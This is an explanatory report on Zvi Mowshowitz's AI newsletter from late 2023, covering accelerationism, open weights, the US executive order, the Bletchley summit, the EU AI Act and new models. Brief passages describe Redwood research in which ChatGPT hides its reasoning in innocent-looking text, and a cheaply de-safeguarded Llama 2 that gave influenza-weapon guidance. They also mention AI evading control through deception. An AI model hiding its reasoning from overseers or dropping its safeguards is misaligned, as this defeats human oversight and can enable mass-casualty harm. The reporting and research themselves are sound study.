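# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, October to December 2023

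## The newsletter and the dispute over accelerating AI

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, appears on Substack and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, philosophy and the dangers of advanced AI. He studied mathematics at Columbia University and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, entering its Hall of Fame in 2007. He also worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, introduced him as an "information hyperprocessor".

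Mowshowitz likes current AI systems and urges people to use them. He calls their everyday practical usefulness "mundane utility". He also thinks that much more capable systems could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future, a danger that people in the field call existential risk. From October to December 2023 he argued repeatedly with people who share his enthusiasm for technology but reject his fear of advanced AI. This dispute underlies much of what he wrote in those months about laws, companies and the crisis at OpenAI.

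### Weekly issues and long posts

Each weekly issue is a numbered roundup of the week's AI news, sorted under recurring headings. When a single event or document would take up too much of the roundup, Mowshowitz covers it in a separate article, called a long post.

Issue number 36, of 2 November 2023, is a good example of the newsletter, partly because it has very little on two events of that week, President Biden's signing of an executive order on AI and the British government's international summit at Bletchley Park. Mowshowitz had put his reading of the order into one long post and other people's reactions into another. He left the summit for later, along with the companies' responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which are written statements of which AI capabilities require which safeguards and when the company would pause. He advised readers with time for only one thing that week to read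 the post on the order.

About twenty sections remain. The early ones cover what AI does now, starting with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", followed by image generation, fakes and spam, and employment ("They Took Our Jobs"). Job openings and product news come next, then regulation, podcasts, the rhetoric of the debate, and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" comes near the end, and the issue ends with jokes.

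Within a section, Mowshowitz usually quotes what someone wrote and then responds to it. Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained ChatGPT to encode its reasoning in an innocent-looking sentence, and the model answered better with the hidden reasoning than with none. Mowshowitz quotes Roger at length and doubts that this particular example should worry anyone, but draws the general rule that if developers punish a visible behaviour that gets better results, they will probably get the same behaviour in a hidden form. He responds more briefly to a think tank's estimate that AI put more than 4.4 million Californian jobs at significant risk, objecting that it gave no dates, so he could not tell what would have to happen for it to prove correct.

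Because of this pace, Mowshowitz sometimes shares material before he has read or heard it in full. In the same issue he recommends a three-hour interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that he has not yet heard, and he passes on a long survey of alignment research that he has not read in detail. He says so each time, so readers can give these mentions less weight. Still, a weekly issue is better evidence of what he thought that week than of what a paper contains.

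These were the quarter's main events, with the places where he took them up:

- 16 October: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls for faster technological development, AI included. Mowshowitz comments on it in issue 36 and again in December.
- 24 October: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues publish "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress".
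- 30 October: Biden signs the executive order. Mowshowitz writes "On the Executive Order" and the companion post of reactions.
- 1 and 2 November: governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park. "On the UK Summit" follows within days.
- 17 to 22 November: OpenAI's board dismisses the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returns. A run of long posts begins with "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend".
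- 27 November: Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, proposes a selective kind of acceleration. Mowshowitz discusses it at the head of *AI #40*.
- 1 December: Forbes names the man behind the account "Beff Jezos". Mowshowitz responds with *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*.
- 6 December: Google announces Gemini, its new line of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time). It gets a long post, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #41*, reminds readers that the strongest version is not out yet.
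- 8 December: negotiators reach a political deal on the EU AI Act. In *AI #42* Mowshowitz refuses to analyse it until he can find out what is in it.
- 18 December: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, a document of the RSP type. Mowshowitz, in *AI #43*, calls it "an excellent start" and points to a long post.
- 27 December: The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Mowshowitz, in *AI #44*, expects the newspaper to win unless the parties settle.

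### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, and his manifesto consists largely of short sentences that begin "We believe". He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He says markets direct invention and the public gets most of the benefit, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of technology capture about 2 per cent of its value. He believes AI adds to the supply of intelligence, which he thinks drives all other progress. He therefore argues that slowing AI would cause deaths it could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the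 slogans of what he sees as a six-decade campaign against technology.

Andreessen hardly addresses the question that matters most to Mowshowitz, whether people can keep control of systems more capable than they are. He says that humans will always be the masters of technology and that all the machines work for us, but he offers no argument for extending this to a machine that can make its own plans.

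In issue 36 Mowshowitz linked to a criticism by the writer Zan Tafakri, who places his optimism in human knowledge rather than in technology itself, and hoped that this would end the discussion of the manifesto. In December he was ruder, calling the accelerationist position "the pro-technology incarnation of Lawful Stupid", a gamers' term for a character who follows a code even when it makes no sense to do so. He put the manifesto in the same category.

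Yet the two want similar things on most technology. Andreessen thinks nuclear fission is a readily available way to meet the demand for clean energy, and that failing to build it is a catastrophic mistake. Mowshowitz places himself and almost everyone worried about existential risk in the 99th percentile of support for nuclear power. He also dislikes a good deal of AI regulation. A California bill, AB 331, would have required anyone who used an "automated decision tool" for a consequential decision to assess its impact every year. Mowshowitz concluded from the bill's definitions that an Excel spreadsheet would count, and called it "an absurdly bad bill".

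He locates the disagreement in a forecast. Somebody who doubts that AI will transform the world soon should, he thinks, treat it like any other technology and mostly let people build it and profit from it. Somebody who expects the transformation has to ask whether humans come through it. One piece of news can then support opposite policies. When Suhail, the founder of the image company Playground AI, wrote that Nvidia's next chips would bring gains of 70 per cent, Mowshowitz observed that Suhail would take this as a reason to fight any cap on computing power, whereas he took it as a reason to want one urgently. (Such a cap needs a compute threshold, an amount of computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies to a model or computing cluster.)

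Andreessen does not fit this division very well, because he expects an "intelligence takeoff" but still writes about AI as a tool. The dispute with him is less about how powerful AI will become than about whether humans will keep control of that power by default.

### e/acc and the unmasking of Beff Jezos

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement behind the December post, wants developers to build AI as fast as possible. Its name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of EA works on existential risk. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The movement goes further than Andreessen, who put Jezos first on his list of "patron saints".

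One reader thought Mowshowitz was not curious about Jezos's actual views, and replied to the post with passages from e/acc's manifesto. The manifesto argues that evolution will favour higher forms of intelligence because they are better at finding and using resources. It says that most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and that consciousness will have to move onto non-biological hardware to reach it. It declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and compares the wish to stay human with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. It also rejects the fear of "zombie" intelligence, meaning systems that are clever but feel nothing, and predicts that conscious minds will outcompete them.

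Another commenter passed on a friend's defence of e/acc, which added the premise that markets align whatever they produce. By this argument, an AI that murdered humanity would be an economic loss, so acceleration will not produce such an AI. On this reading, e/acc is a theory of alignment by default, and people who call its followers indifferent to human death are smearing them.

In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Mowshowitz charges more bluntly that Jezos supports actions which Jezos himself thinks would probably kill all humans, and considers that result good. He limits the charge to Jezos, the founder of e/acc, because surveys suggested that perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed such a view, and he suspects that most of the others have not thought the scenario through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced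 AI will kill everyone, saw little to debate with Jezos because, as far as he could tell, they agreed on which actions lead to which outcomes and differed over whether the outcome was terrible.

The passages from the manifesto support only part of this. The manifesto accepts that minds of another kind may succeed humanity, but the passages do not show that it expects a massacre, and its defenders deny that it does. Much of the dispute depends on the claim that conscious systems beat unconscious ones, for which, as another reader complained, neither camp had offered evidence or even a testable prediction. A world of happy machines without people would still satisfy the manifesto as quoted, which is enough to support Mowshowitz's main objection, because he wants people to survive. Readers also disagreed about how much could be inferred from the text. One thought that Jezos deliberately hid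 his meaning under irony and technical-sounding nonsense.

Mowshowitz sided with Jezos without reservation over the unmasking. Forbes had used voice-matching software to identify Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a computing start-up called Extropic. The magazine said that naming him was in the public interest because the account's influence was growing. It denied that naming the owner of a prominent account was doxxing, the exposure of a private person's identity. Mowshowitz answered that there is nothing wrong with building a reputation under a pseudonym, and that the rule against doxxing holds even for someone whose policies you expect to kill you and everyone you love. He said he had not seen anyone defend Forbes.

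The rest of the post is angrier and concerns manners. Mike Solana, a technology writer, had called e/acc a funny meme and not even a movement. Mowshowitz replied that memes do not write manifestos, wear badges of loyalty or demand that everyone treat their critics as criminals. A reader reasonably answered that groups of people who share a meme do all of these things. Mowshowitz described e/acc as effective altruism's "Waluigi", a position that people arrive at by inverting an opponent's. The name comes from Luigi's spiteful double in Nintendo's games. He thought the tone had got much worse since the OpenAI crisis in November, and he warned accelerationists that it would hurt them. They could win inside Silicon Valley by calling a critic a "decel", but in national politics they would face a public that already disliked their views, and they would already have insulted their natural allies,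 the pro-technology libertarians.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin, the ally Mowshowitz hoped for, had published *My techno-optimism* a week earlier. He created the Ethereum blockchain and has more standing with technologists than most people who worry about AI. His essay begins by agreeing with Andreessen that technology has brought great benefits. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars appear only as dips on the chart, and delaying such progress by a decade would do great harm. But Buterin argues that the gains depended on the direction of progress as well as its speed. A new version of a technology often solves a problem that an earlier version caused, as with smog or the ozone layer, but in each case people had to decide to solve it because profit alone would not have been enough.

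He argues that AI is unlike the telephone or the printing press because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one. He gives the standard argument from instrumental convergence: almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less risk of interference, so a superintelligent system has reason to take the Earth's resources and treat humans as a threat, whatever its final goal. He notes that machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent on average.

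Human survival alone would not satisfy Buterin. The happiest future with superintelligent AI that people could name to him was that of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where humans are in effect pets. He thinks futures in which people still give the orders look unstable, because civilisations that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. He also fears that AI could let a handful of rulers hold a country indefinitely. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and fight for them, and some of those people refuse, but AI could read the surveillance and robots could serve as the army.

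From this he derives d/acc, a proposal to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular. Where defence is easy, he argues, free societies last, and Switzerland's mountains are his example. He sorts the work into four fields:

- resilient physical infrastructure, such as satellite internet and the means to live without long supply chains;
- protection against disease, such as air filtering, early detection of outbreaks and fast vaccines;
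- computer security, including cryptographic proofs that let people prove a fact about themselves, such as being a citizen of some country, without revealing which citizen they are;
- tools against deception, such as Twitter's Community Notes, which favour corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

Buterin concedes that none of this deals with superintelligence. He argues that a single international project would tend to become a world government, which people do not trust anyone to run. In all nine small polls he ran online, a majority preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a monopoly with a ten-year lead, whoever held the monopoly. His followers are not representative of the public, but the results were strikingly consistent. A balance among many competing AIs also seems fragile to him. Even in Ethereum, it took deliberate effort to bring the dominant software's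 share below half. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, he explained the problem mathematically. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay fixed, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and one sudden breakthrough could give all the power to whoever makes it.

Buterin's remaining option is for people to merge with AI, so that they share in superintelligence instead of confronting it. He would start with tools that keep a person involved at every step, then move to brain-computer interfaces that cut the time of each exchange between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps end by uploading minds to computers.

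Mowshowitz called Buterin's essay the bright spot of a brutal two weeks. In *AI #40* he agrees with its statement of the problem and credits Buterin with winning praise from both people worried about AI and e/acc supporters while saying openly that AI might kill everyone. He does not think the essay's solutions work for AI. He considers merging humans with AI "a confused concept" that nobody has thought through, and he sees little hope of a stable result.

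He does not spell out the objection there, but it follows from Buterin's own reasoning. If competition puts a civilisation that keeps slow humans in command at a disadvantage, it should do the same to a hybrid mind with a slow human part, and there would be pressure to drop that part. The objection does not apply to the rest of d/acc, because vaccines and secure software are worth having whether or not anyone solves the problem of superintelligence.

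### The argument over open weights

Buterin's distrust of monopoly conflicted with what many prominent researchers were asking of governments. In "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted regulators to register models, monitor the use of supercomputers, protect whistleblowers and test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities before release. They also wanted developers to be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, pause it when worrying capabilities appear, and require access controls and security that would withstand state-backed hackers.

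No company could meet those last conditions and also release a model with open weights. Releasing open weights means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it, which makes protecting them from spies pointless.

Mowshowitz covers open models under a recurring heading, "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This". His evidence in issue 36 came from a hackathon at MIT, where participants could use a "Spicy" version of Meta's open model Llama 2 whose safeguards had been removed for about $200. This version would guide a user through making the 1918 influenza virus. A reader asked how so little money could undo Meta's expensive safety training. Mowshowitz replied that good safeguards have to be precise to avoid blocking harmless requests, while removing them takes no such precision. On this reasoning, a developer cannot make an open model safe by spending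 more on the training, and the only remedy Mowshowitz sees is to keep the weights private.

Critics joked, with a serious point, that the organisers had trained a model on published virology papers, found that it could now relay their contents, and concluded that governments should ban it. Mowshowitz would gladly restrict the research as well, but he says the papers already exist and until now only a few experts could use them. Terrorist groups and apocalyptic cults have sought biological weapons and failed because they lacked expertise, and a model that tutors them patiently makes that expertise easier to acquire. This is plausible, but the hackathon showed only that a model stripped of its safeguards will answer, not that its answers get an amateur further than a search engine would.

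Defenders of open release have a stronger argument when they talk about power, because they can concede the danger of misuse and still object to the harms of restricting access. If only a few companies and governments may hold the best models, everyone else depends on their good behaviour, and the small ruling group Buterin described would have the tool it needs. Mowshowitz is impatient with this argument when it becomes a claim that every restriction is authoritarian. A reader pressed him, arguing that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, preventing disaster would take severe control over chips and research. The same reader thought that milder steps, such as tracking chips and lowering a compute threshold every year, would still cut the risk considerably. Mowshowitz agreed that some restrictions would be oppressive, but held that others would do much good without being oppressive.

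Buterin suggested a compromise that would ban the most advanced research and require open source for whatever remains legal, which would also make racing less profitable. The dispute would then be over which research to ban, and Llama 2, the model in Mowshowitz's example, was well behind the most advanced models even in 2023. Buterin and Verdon were still debating who should control AI, and what open source does for everyone else, when Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* in April 2026.

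## The US executive order, the Bletchley summit and the EU AI Act

Until the autumn of 2023, arguments over which AI research to restrict were mostly about hypothetical laws. Then, in under six weeks, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, governments met at Bletchley Park, and the European Union agreed on the outline of its AI Act. Mowshowitz read every line of the order, wrote a long and fairly positive post on the summit, and put off judging the European law.

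### Executive Order 14110

The order is a little under 20,000 words long, and Mowshowitz spent Halloween reading it. He concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from one part of the government to another. Some departments had to study a problem and report on it, and others then had to write reports about those reports. He went through the sections on workers, discrimination, privacy, healthcare and education and found almost no new rules in them.

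He made exceptions for a few provisions. The order required officials to ease the visa process for people skilled in AI, which he thought sensible and wanted them to do in every field. It also required them to tighten the screening of synthetic DNA purchases so that nobody could easily buy the makings of a dangerous pathogen, and he hoped that even pure accelerationists would support that. The main exception was the requirement that companies tell the government about the largest AI projects.

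That duty applied to any company developing what the order called a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The company had to report its training plans, the security around them, who held the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Nothing in this stopped the company from training the model or releasing it. The order left the exact technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce and set three thresholds for the meantime:

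- for a model, more than 10^26 operations in training;
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a computing cluster in a single data centre, a capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

The model thresholds are measured in total operations and the cluster threshold in operations per second, so dividing a model threshold by the cluster threshold gives a training time. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model that reaches the general threshold. Mowshowitz quotes this calculation from a Twitter user, George Mathew, who added that the same cluster could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in 52 minutes. Both figures assume that the machines run at their theoretical maximum speed, which real training runs do not reach. At 40 per cent of that speed, the 12-day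 run would take about 29 days.

These thresholds were high for 2023. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, estimated that the cluster threshold was equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and knew of no public information about a cluster that size. Outside estimates for GPT-4 ranged from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Open models were much further below the training threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

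Mowshowitz had argued for a number like this and called the thresholds well chosen. He thought a lower figure would have seemed unreasonable and provoked more resistance, while a higher one would have had too little effect. He acknowledged a real risk that the threshold was too high, because he expected any model that exceeded it and improved on its predecessors to pose "substantial existential risk".

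Within weeks, Google's Gemini showed how close the leading developers were to the order's threshold for training a model. In *AI #42* Mowshowitz passed on an estimate that its strongest version had taken 9.0 × 10^25 operations, just under that threshold, and added drily, "what a coincidence". It probably was a coincidence, because the estimate had wide error bars and Google announced Gemini only five weeks after the order, so it must have planned most of the training before the threshold was public. A week earlier Mowshowitz had noted, more usefully, that Google trained Gemini across several separate blocks of chips at once, and that this raised "troubling governance questions" for anyone hoping to supervise such training. The order's threshold for computing clusters counted only machines in a single data centre, so a company could split a run between sites that each stayed below it, although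 the finished model would still count towards the training threshold.

His one serious complaint was about the definition of AI, which the White House took from an existing statute. It covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Mowshowitz found this too narrow, because a system that generated its own objectives might fall outside it, and he was not sure that the image generator DALL-E counted. He also found it too broad, and asked whether it covered an automatic toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write an alternative that excluded simple statistical methods and programs that only follow fixed rules, and rated it above the official text.

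The bad definition of AI mattered less for the reporting duty than Mowshowitz suggested, because simple devices will never reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. It mattered more to the many agencies that had to write guidance about "AI" in general. The reporting duty depended instead on the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which he thought was mostly excellent. One of that definition's examples of danger was a model that evades human control through deception. The order came no closer than this to existential risk, and Mowshowitz was sorry that its statement of purpose didn't mention it.

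### The fear that the rules would tighten

Mowshowitz collected other people's reactions to the order in a companion post. People worried about AI were cautiously optimistic, while many others were furious. Suhail of Playground AI offered at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit against any agency that tried to carry out the order. Calmer critics conceded that its demands were light but objected to what they would lead to. Nabeel Qureshi, a technology writer, said that regulations usually start out reasonable and then only get stricter, as with institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into binding ones.

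Mowshowitz has more sympathy for this argument than most people who want AI regulated. He thinks such ratchets are common and are strangling much of modern life, and he said he would gladly join the critics on almost any other subject. He first answered that the burden was tiny compared with the cost of the computing. The developer of an obviously safe system would only have to write down how much computation it used, where, and which standard tests it ran. One critic thought the questions about protecting weights amounted to a ban on large open models. Mowshowitz replied that someone would only have to send an email saying that the protective measure was to post the weights on Torrent.

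The critics proposed regulating applications instead of models. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, warned that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", so a fixed threshold would eventually cover small companies too. Jim Fan of Nvidia added that a small vision model, an ethnicity classifier and a gun on a robot dog would make a killing machine with a fraction of the computation. Fan's example shows that a compute threshold misses some dangerous systems, but it is not a reason to leave the largest ones unregulated.

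Mowshowitz thought that regulating applications could not work for very capable models. Once anyone can download and modify such a model, people will put it to every possible use, including illegal ones. Even if a model stays on a company's servers, officials would have to check what every user asked for, which is far more intrusive than monitoring a few enormous data centres. He agreed that a fixed computing threshold would apply to more developers over time. But because algorithms are improving, training with 10^26 operations produces a more capable model each year, so the government might have to lower the threshold instead of raising it.

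Mowshowitz did not expect the reporting rule to grow into an undue burden, though he thought it possible. One Substack reader replied that it was "a guarantee", because this happens with every regulation. Another argued that people who fear AI object before dangerous systems appear, so opponents of regulation should likewise fight while the rule required only reports. This is a good argument, and Mowshowitz's own post strengthens it, because he wrote that he hoped the reporting regime would lead to real compliance rules and that the ability to interfere with AI development was ultimately the point. The critics were right about the direction he wanted, but disagreed with him about whether it would be a disaster.

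Some of his readers thought the order did too little. A commenter on LessWrong argued that 10^26 operations was far too high a threshold for a rule that only asked companies to report, since many people saw a real chance that a model of that size could threaten humanity within three to five years. The commenter said that reporting would be a small burden, and that the public would hardly side with companies that admitted their technology might cause extinction but refused to tell the government what they were doing. The commenter also claimed that very few companies trained models above 10^20 operations. That cannot be right, because a single H100 reaches that total in about 14 hours on Heim's figures.

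The main argument does not depend on that number, and a threshold of 10^25 or 10^24 would have addressed much of it. Mowshowitz replied on political grounds. He thought that if the rule had immediately reached beyond the major companies, the reaction would have been quite bad, and that the administration would have been hard to persuade in the first place. He added that he might be wrong, but he was probably right, given how people reacted to a rule that applied to almost nobody.

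President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so nobody found out whether it would have become stricter. Because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, this one is a poor test of a theory about regulation in general. The White House later issued an order on AI oversight in 2026.

The idea of a compute threshold outlasted the order. One reader argued in 2023 that the terms the order defined mattered more than the duties it imposed. Officials can easily pass a new fire rule for restaurants because the law already defines a restaurant, and the order similarly defined "model weights" and training compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier model safety, supports this reading because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

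### The Bletchley summit

In his post on the executive order, Mowshowitz complained that China was missing from its list of international partners. As far as he could tell, nobody in Washington had asked China to take part. The British government did ask, and on 1 November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the United States, the European Union and some 25 other countries.

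This was among his main reasons for calling the summit a success. Another was that South Korea and France had each promised to host a later one. He also gave weight to the safety policies leading AI companies had published at the British government's request. Britain was setting up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and had commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. One reader was struck that the institute planned to test models for deception before anyone had clear evidence of a deceptive one, and thought people who considered governments incapable of foresight should reconsider.

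The declaration disappointed Mowshowitz. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not mention extinction. He thought "catastrophic" would have to do. He did value the distinction it drew between ordinary AI, for which each country would choose rules to suit its circumstances, and frontier models, for which the signatories promised to cooperate more closely on specific risks. Six months earlier, he wrote, he would have been thrilled to hear that governments would get this far.

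Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had earlier named the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. He avoided the subject at the end of the summit, and Mowshowitz thought he did so to preserve the consensus. A reporter reminded Sunak of his advice not to lose sleep over existential risk and asked when people should start worrying. Sunak answered that experts disagreed about the danger. Mowshowitz did not see why that should reassure anyone, but he agreed with Sunak's next point, that governments should act despite the uncertainty.

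Others were more critical of the summit. The campaign group Control AI criticised the silence on extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed a letter with trade unions and others that called the meeting a lost opportunity, "dominated by big tech". A LessWrong reader wanted the matter to go to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia would also have a seat. Mowshowitz thought that a full international framework would eventually need Russia and perhaps North Korea, but that China's participation would make this far easier. He was not very confident in his own verdict, and wrote that he would not be surprised if, in five years, people saw the summit either as a watershed or as a day when nothing important happened.

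Much of that verdict depended on later summits. The Seoul summit in May 2024 still focused on safety, and sixteen companies there promised to publish safety frameworks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, called the AI Action Summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Mowshowitz titled his post "The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit" and concluded that a series meant to coordinate governments on safety had ended up coordinating them against it. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

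By his own standard, one of his main reasons for calling Bletchley a success had failed within sixteen months. The institutions did better, with Bengio's group publishing its full report in January 2025. The British institute still tests frontier models, though ministers have replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

### The EU AI Act

The European Union began working on its law before ChatGPT existed, and the last dispute was over foundation models, the kind behind ChatGPT. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that in November 2023 Germany, France and Italy unexpectedly rejected the European Parliament's plan to regulate these models. Negotiators still reached a deal on 8 December.

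Most of the agreement concerned uses of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29*, the agreement regulated high-risk applications such as hiring and credit pricing, and banned a few outright, including social credit scoring. Ng and Fan had recommended this approach to the Americans. But the negotiators also added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". A compromise text, which Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarised from press reports, automatically put every model trained with more than 10^25 operations in the stricter class. The EU's new AI Office could add others based on criteria such as the number of business users.

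That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and a cluster large enough to be reportable under Biden's order could reach it in 28 hours. The EU also places heavier duties on developers above the threshold, who have to evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attack, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders. If the estimate for Gemini was right, the model was at nine times the European threshold, but its size did not require Google to report it under the American order.

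The EU AI Act gave open models broad exemptions. Mistral, a French developer of open models, had lobbied for these exemptions, and VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* treated them as a victory for the company. The exemptions do not cover models that pose a systemic risk. By the estimate above, Llama 2 fell well below the threshold for systemic risk, while an open model of GPT-4's size would probably have crossed it.

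Mowshowitz gave no verdict on any of this. In *AI #42* he asks what the deal says and answers, "I don't know!" He had written a section on the claims in circulation, including that the law exempted open models and that it counted taking an average in Excel as AI, but he removed it because nothing would take effect for several years and he preferred to get it right. The caution was defensible, because the negotiators had not finished the details, though Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) offered a first analysis of the open-source rules that same week, using public information. The following week Mowshowitz reported a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted testing rules like the Act's for powerful models, and he endorsed a critic's point that the EU had weakened its position by exempting its militaries, but he still did not discuss the rules themselves.

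His earlier arguments suggest what he might have said. He had asked for a threshold above which developers must stop releasing weights, and the Act contained a roughly similar one, although it attached duties to open release instead of banning it. But he had also called a US threshold below 10^26 unreasonable, even for a rule that only required reports. In a later post he treated "an EU-style regime" as one of the bad options left if governments could regulate neither computing power nor models. A reader objected that the Act regulates both, which is true of its rules for systemic risk, though most of the law deals with uses.

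The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, less than twenty months after the deal and sooner than Mowshowitz had expected. Developers had to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the law did not specify how. The EU therefore published a voluntary code of practice three weeks before the deadline. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the handful of companies above the threshold.

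The EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which had been due in August 2026. Companies had asked for more time, and European legislators were under growing pressure to go easier on firms in the global AI race, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Bristows' *AI Act Omnibus*. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The European consumer organisation BEUC said that the amendment created "dangerous loopholes", as quoted in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE objected that makers of medical devices would still face overlapping rules.

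## AI companies' new models and written safety policies

None of these laws could have kept a dangerous model off the market in the autumn of 2023. Companies decided for themselves what to train and release, and some had begun to write policies for making those decisions. Such policies rely on the companies' own tests, so it matters whether companies report the results honestly. When Google announced Gemini, Mowshowitz treated the way Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reports its models' abilities as an important sign of its commitment to safety.

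### OpenAI's DevDay and xAI's Grok

OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo at its DevDay developer conference on 6 November. The model is a cheaper version of GPT-4 that accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, or about 300 pages. The company also introduced "GPTs", custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up in conversation by giving them instructions, files and tools. It gave developers an Assistants API, a service for building programs that pursue a goal and use other software to reach it.

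Mowshowitz reviewed the event in *OpenAI DevDay was this week. What delicious and/or terrifying things await?* (2023). He thought the ordinary improvements (lower prices, more recent knowledge and a longer context window) would matter most in the short term. He cited a test in which Greg Kamradt found that the model's recall got worse above 73,000 tokens, especially for facts in the first half of a document. Mowshowitz concluded that users should usually keep their prompts shorter, but that the high limit did no harm. He expected custom GPTs to become very useful as people learned to build them, though he did not yet have access. He was much more doubtful about agents, which he called "where claims of utility go to die".

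McKay Wrigley, a developer, called the new features a 1000x improvement. Mowshowitz could accept "ten times better" in the start-up sense of good enough to displace an existing service, and perhaps even a hundred times better, but not a thousand. He added that if the agents worked far better than anyone expected, it would not be good news for human survival. He also pointed out that this infrastructure would already be in place whenever GPT-5 arrived.

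Elon Musk's company xAI had released its chatbot Grok to a small group of testers the weekend before. According to Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023), Musk wanted a "maximally curious" model because he thought an AI interested in humanity would be inclined to help it survive. In *AI #37*, Mowshowitz mostly judged the product. He thought Grok tried too hard to be funny. He also saw little advance over other chatbots that browse the web, because Grok could search Twitter for current information only when the user typed a command.

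xAI had trained Grok in two months. Mowshowitz thought this was possible because the company had settled for roughly the level of GPT-3.5, where he saw little need to worry about safety anyway. xAI's own benchmarks put Grok ahead of GPT-3.5. He guessed that it was really worth "3.4 GPTs", because new developers often beat GPT-3.5 on benchmarks and then disappoint the people who use the model. xAI had no scaling policy yet.

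### Gemini and the MMLU comparison

Google announced Gemini in three sizes: Ultra, Pro, and Nano, a small version that runs on a phone. Google released Pro to the public first and held back Ultra, the strongest. In *Gemini 1.0* (2023), Mowshowitz called this Google's biggest safety precaution, though Google did not describe it as one. Millions of people would in effect test a harmless model before the company released a stronger one.

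*Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023) reported that Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Ultra scored 90.04 per cent, compared with 89.8 for the experts and 86.4 for GPT-4, the previous best model.

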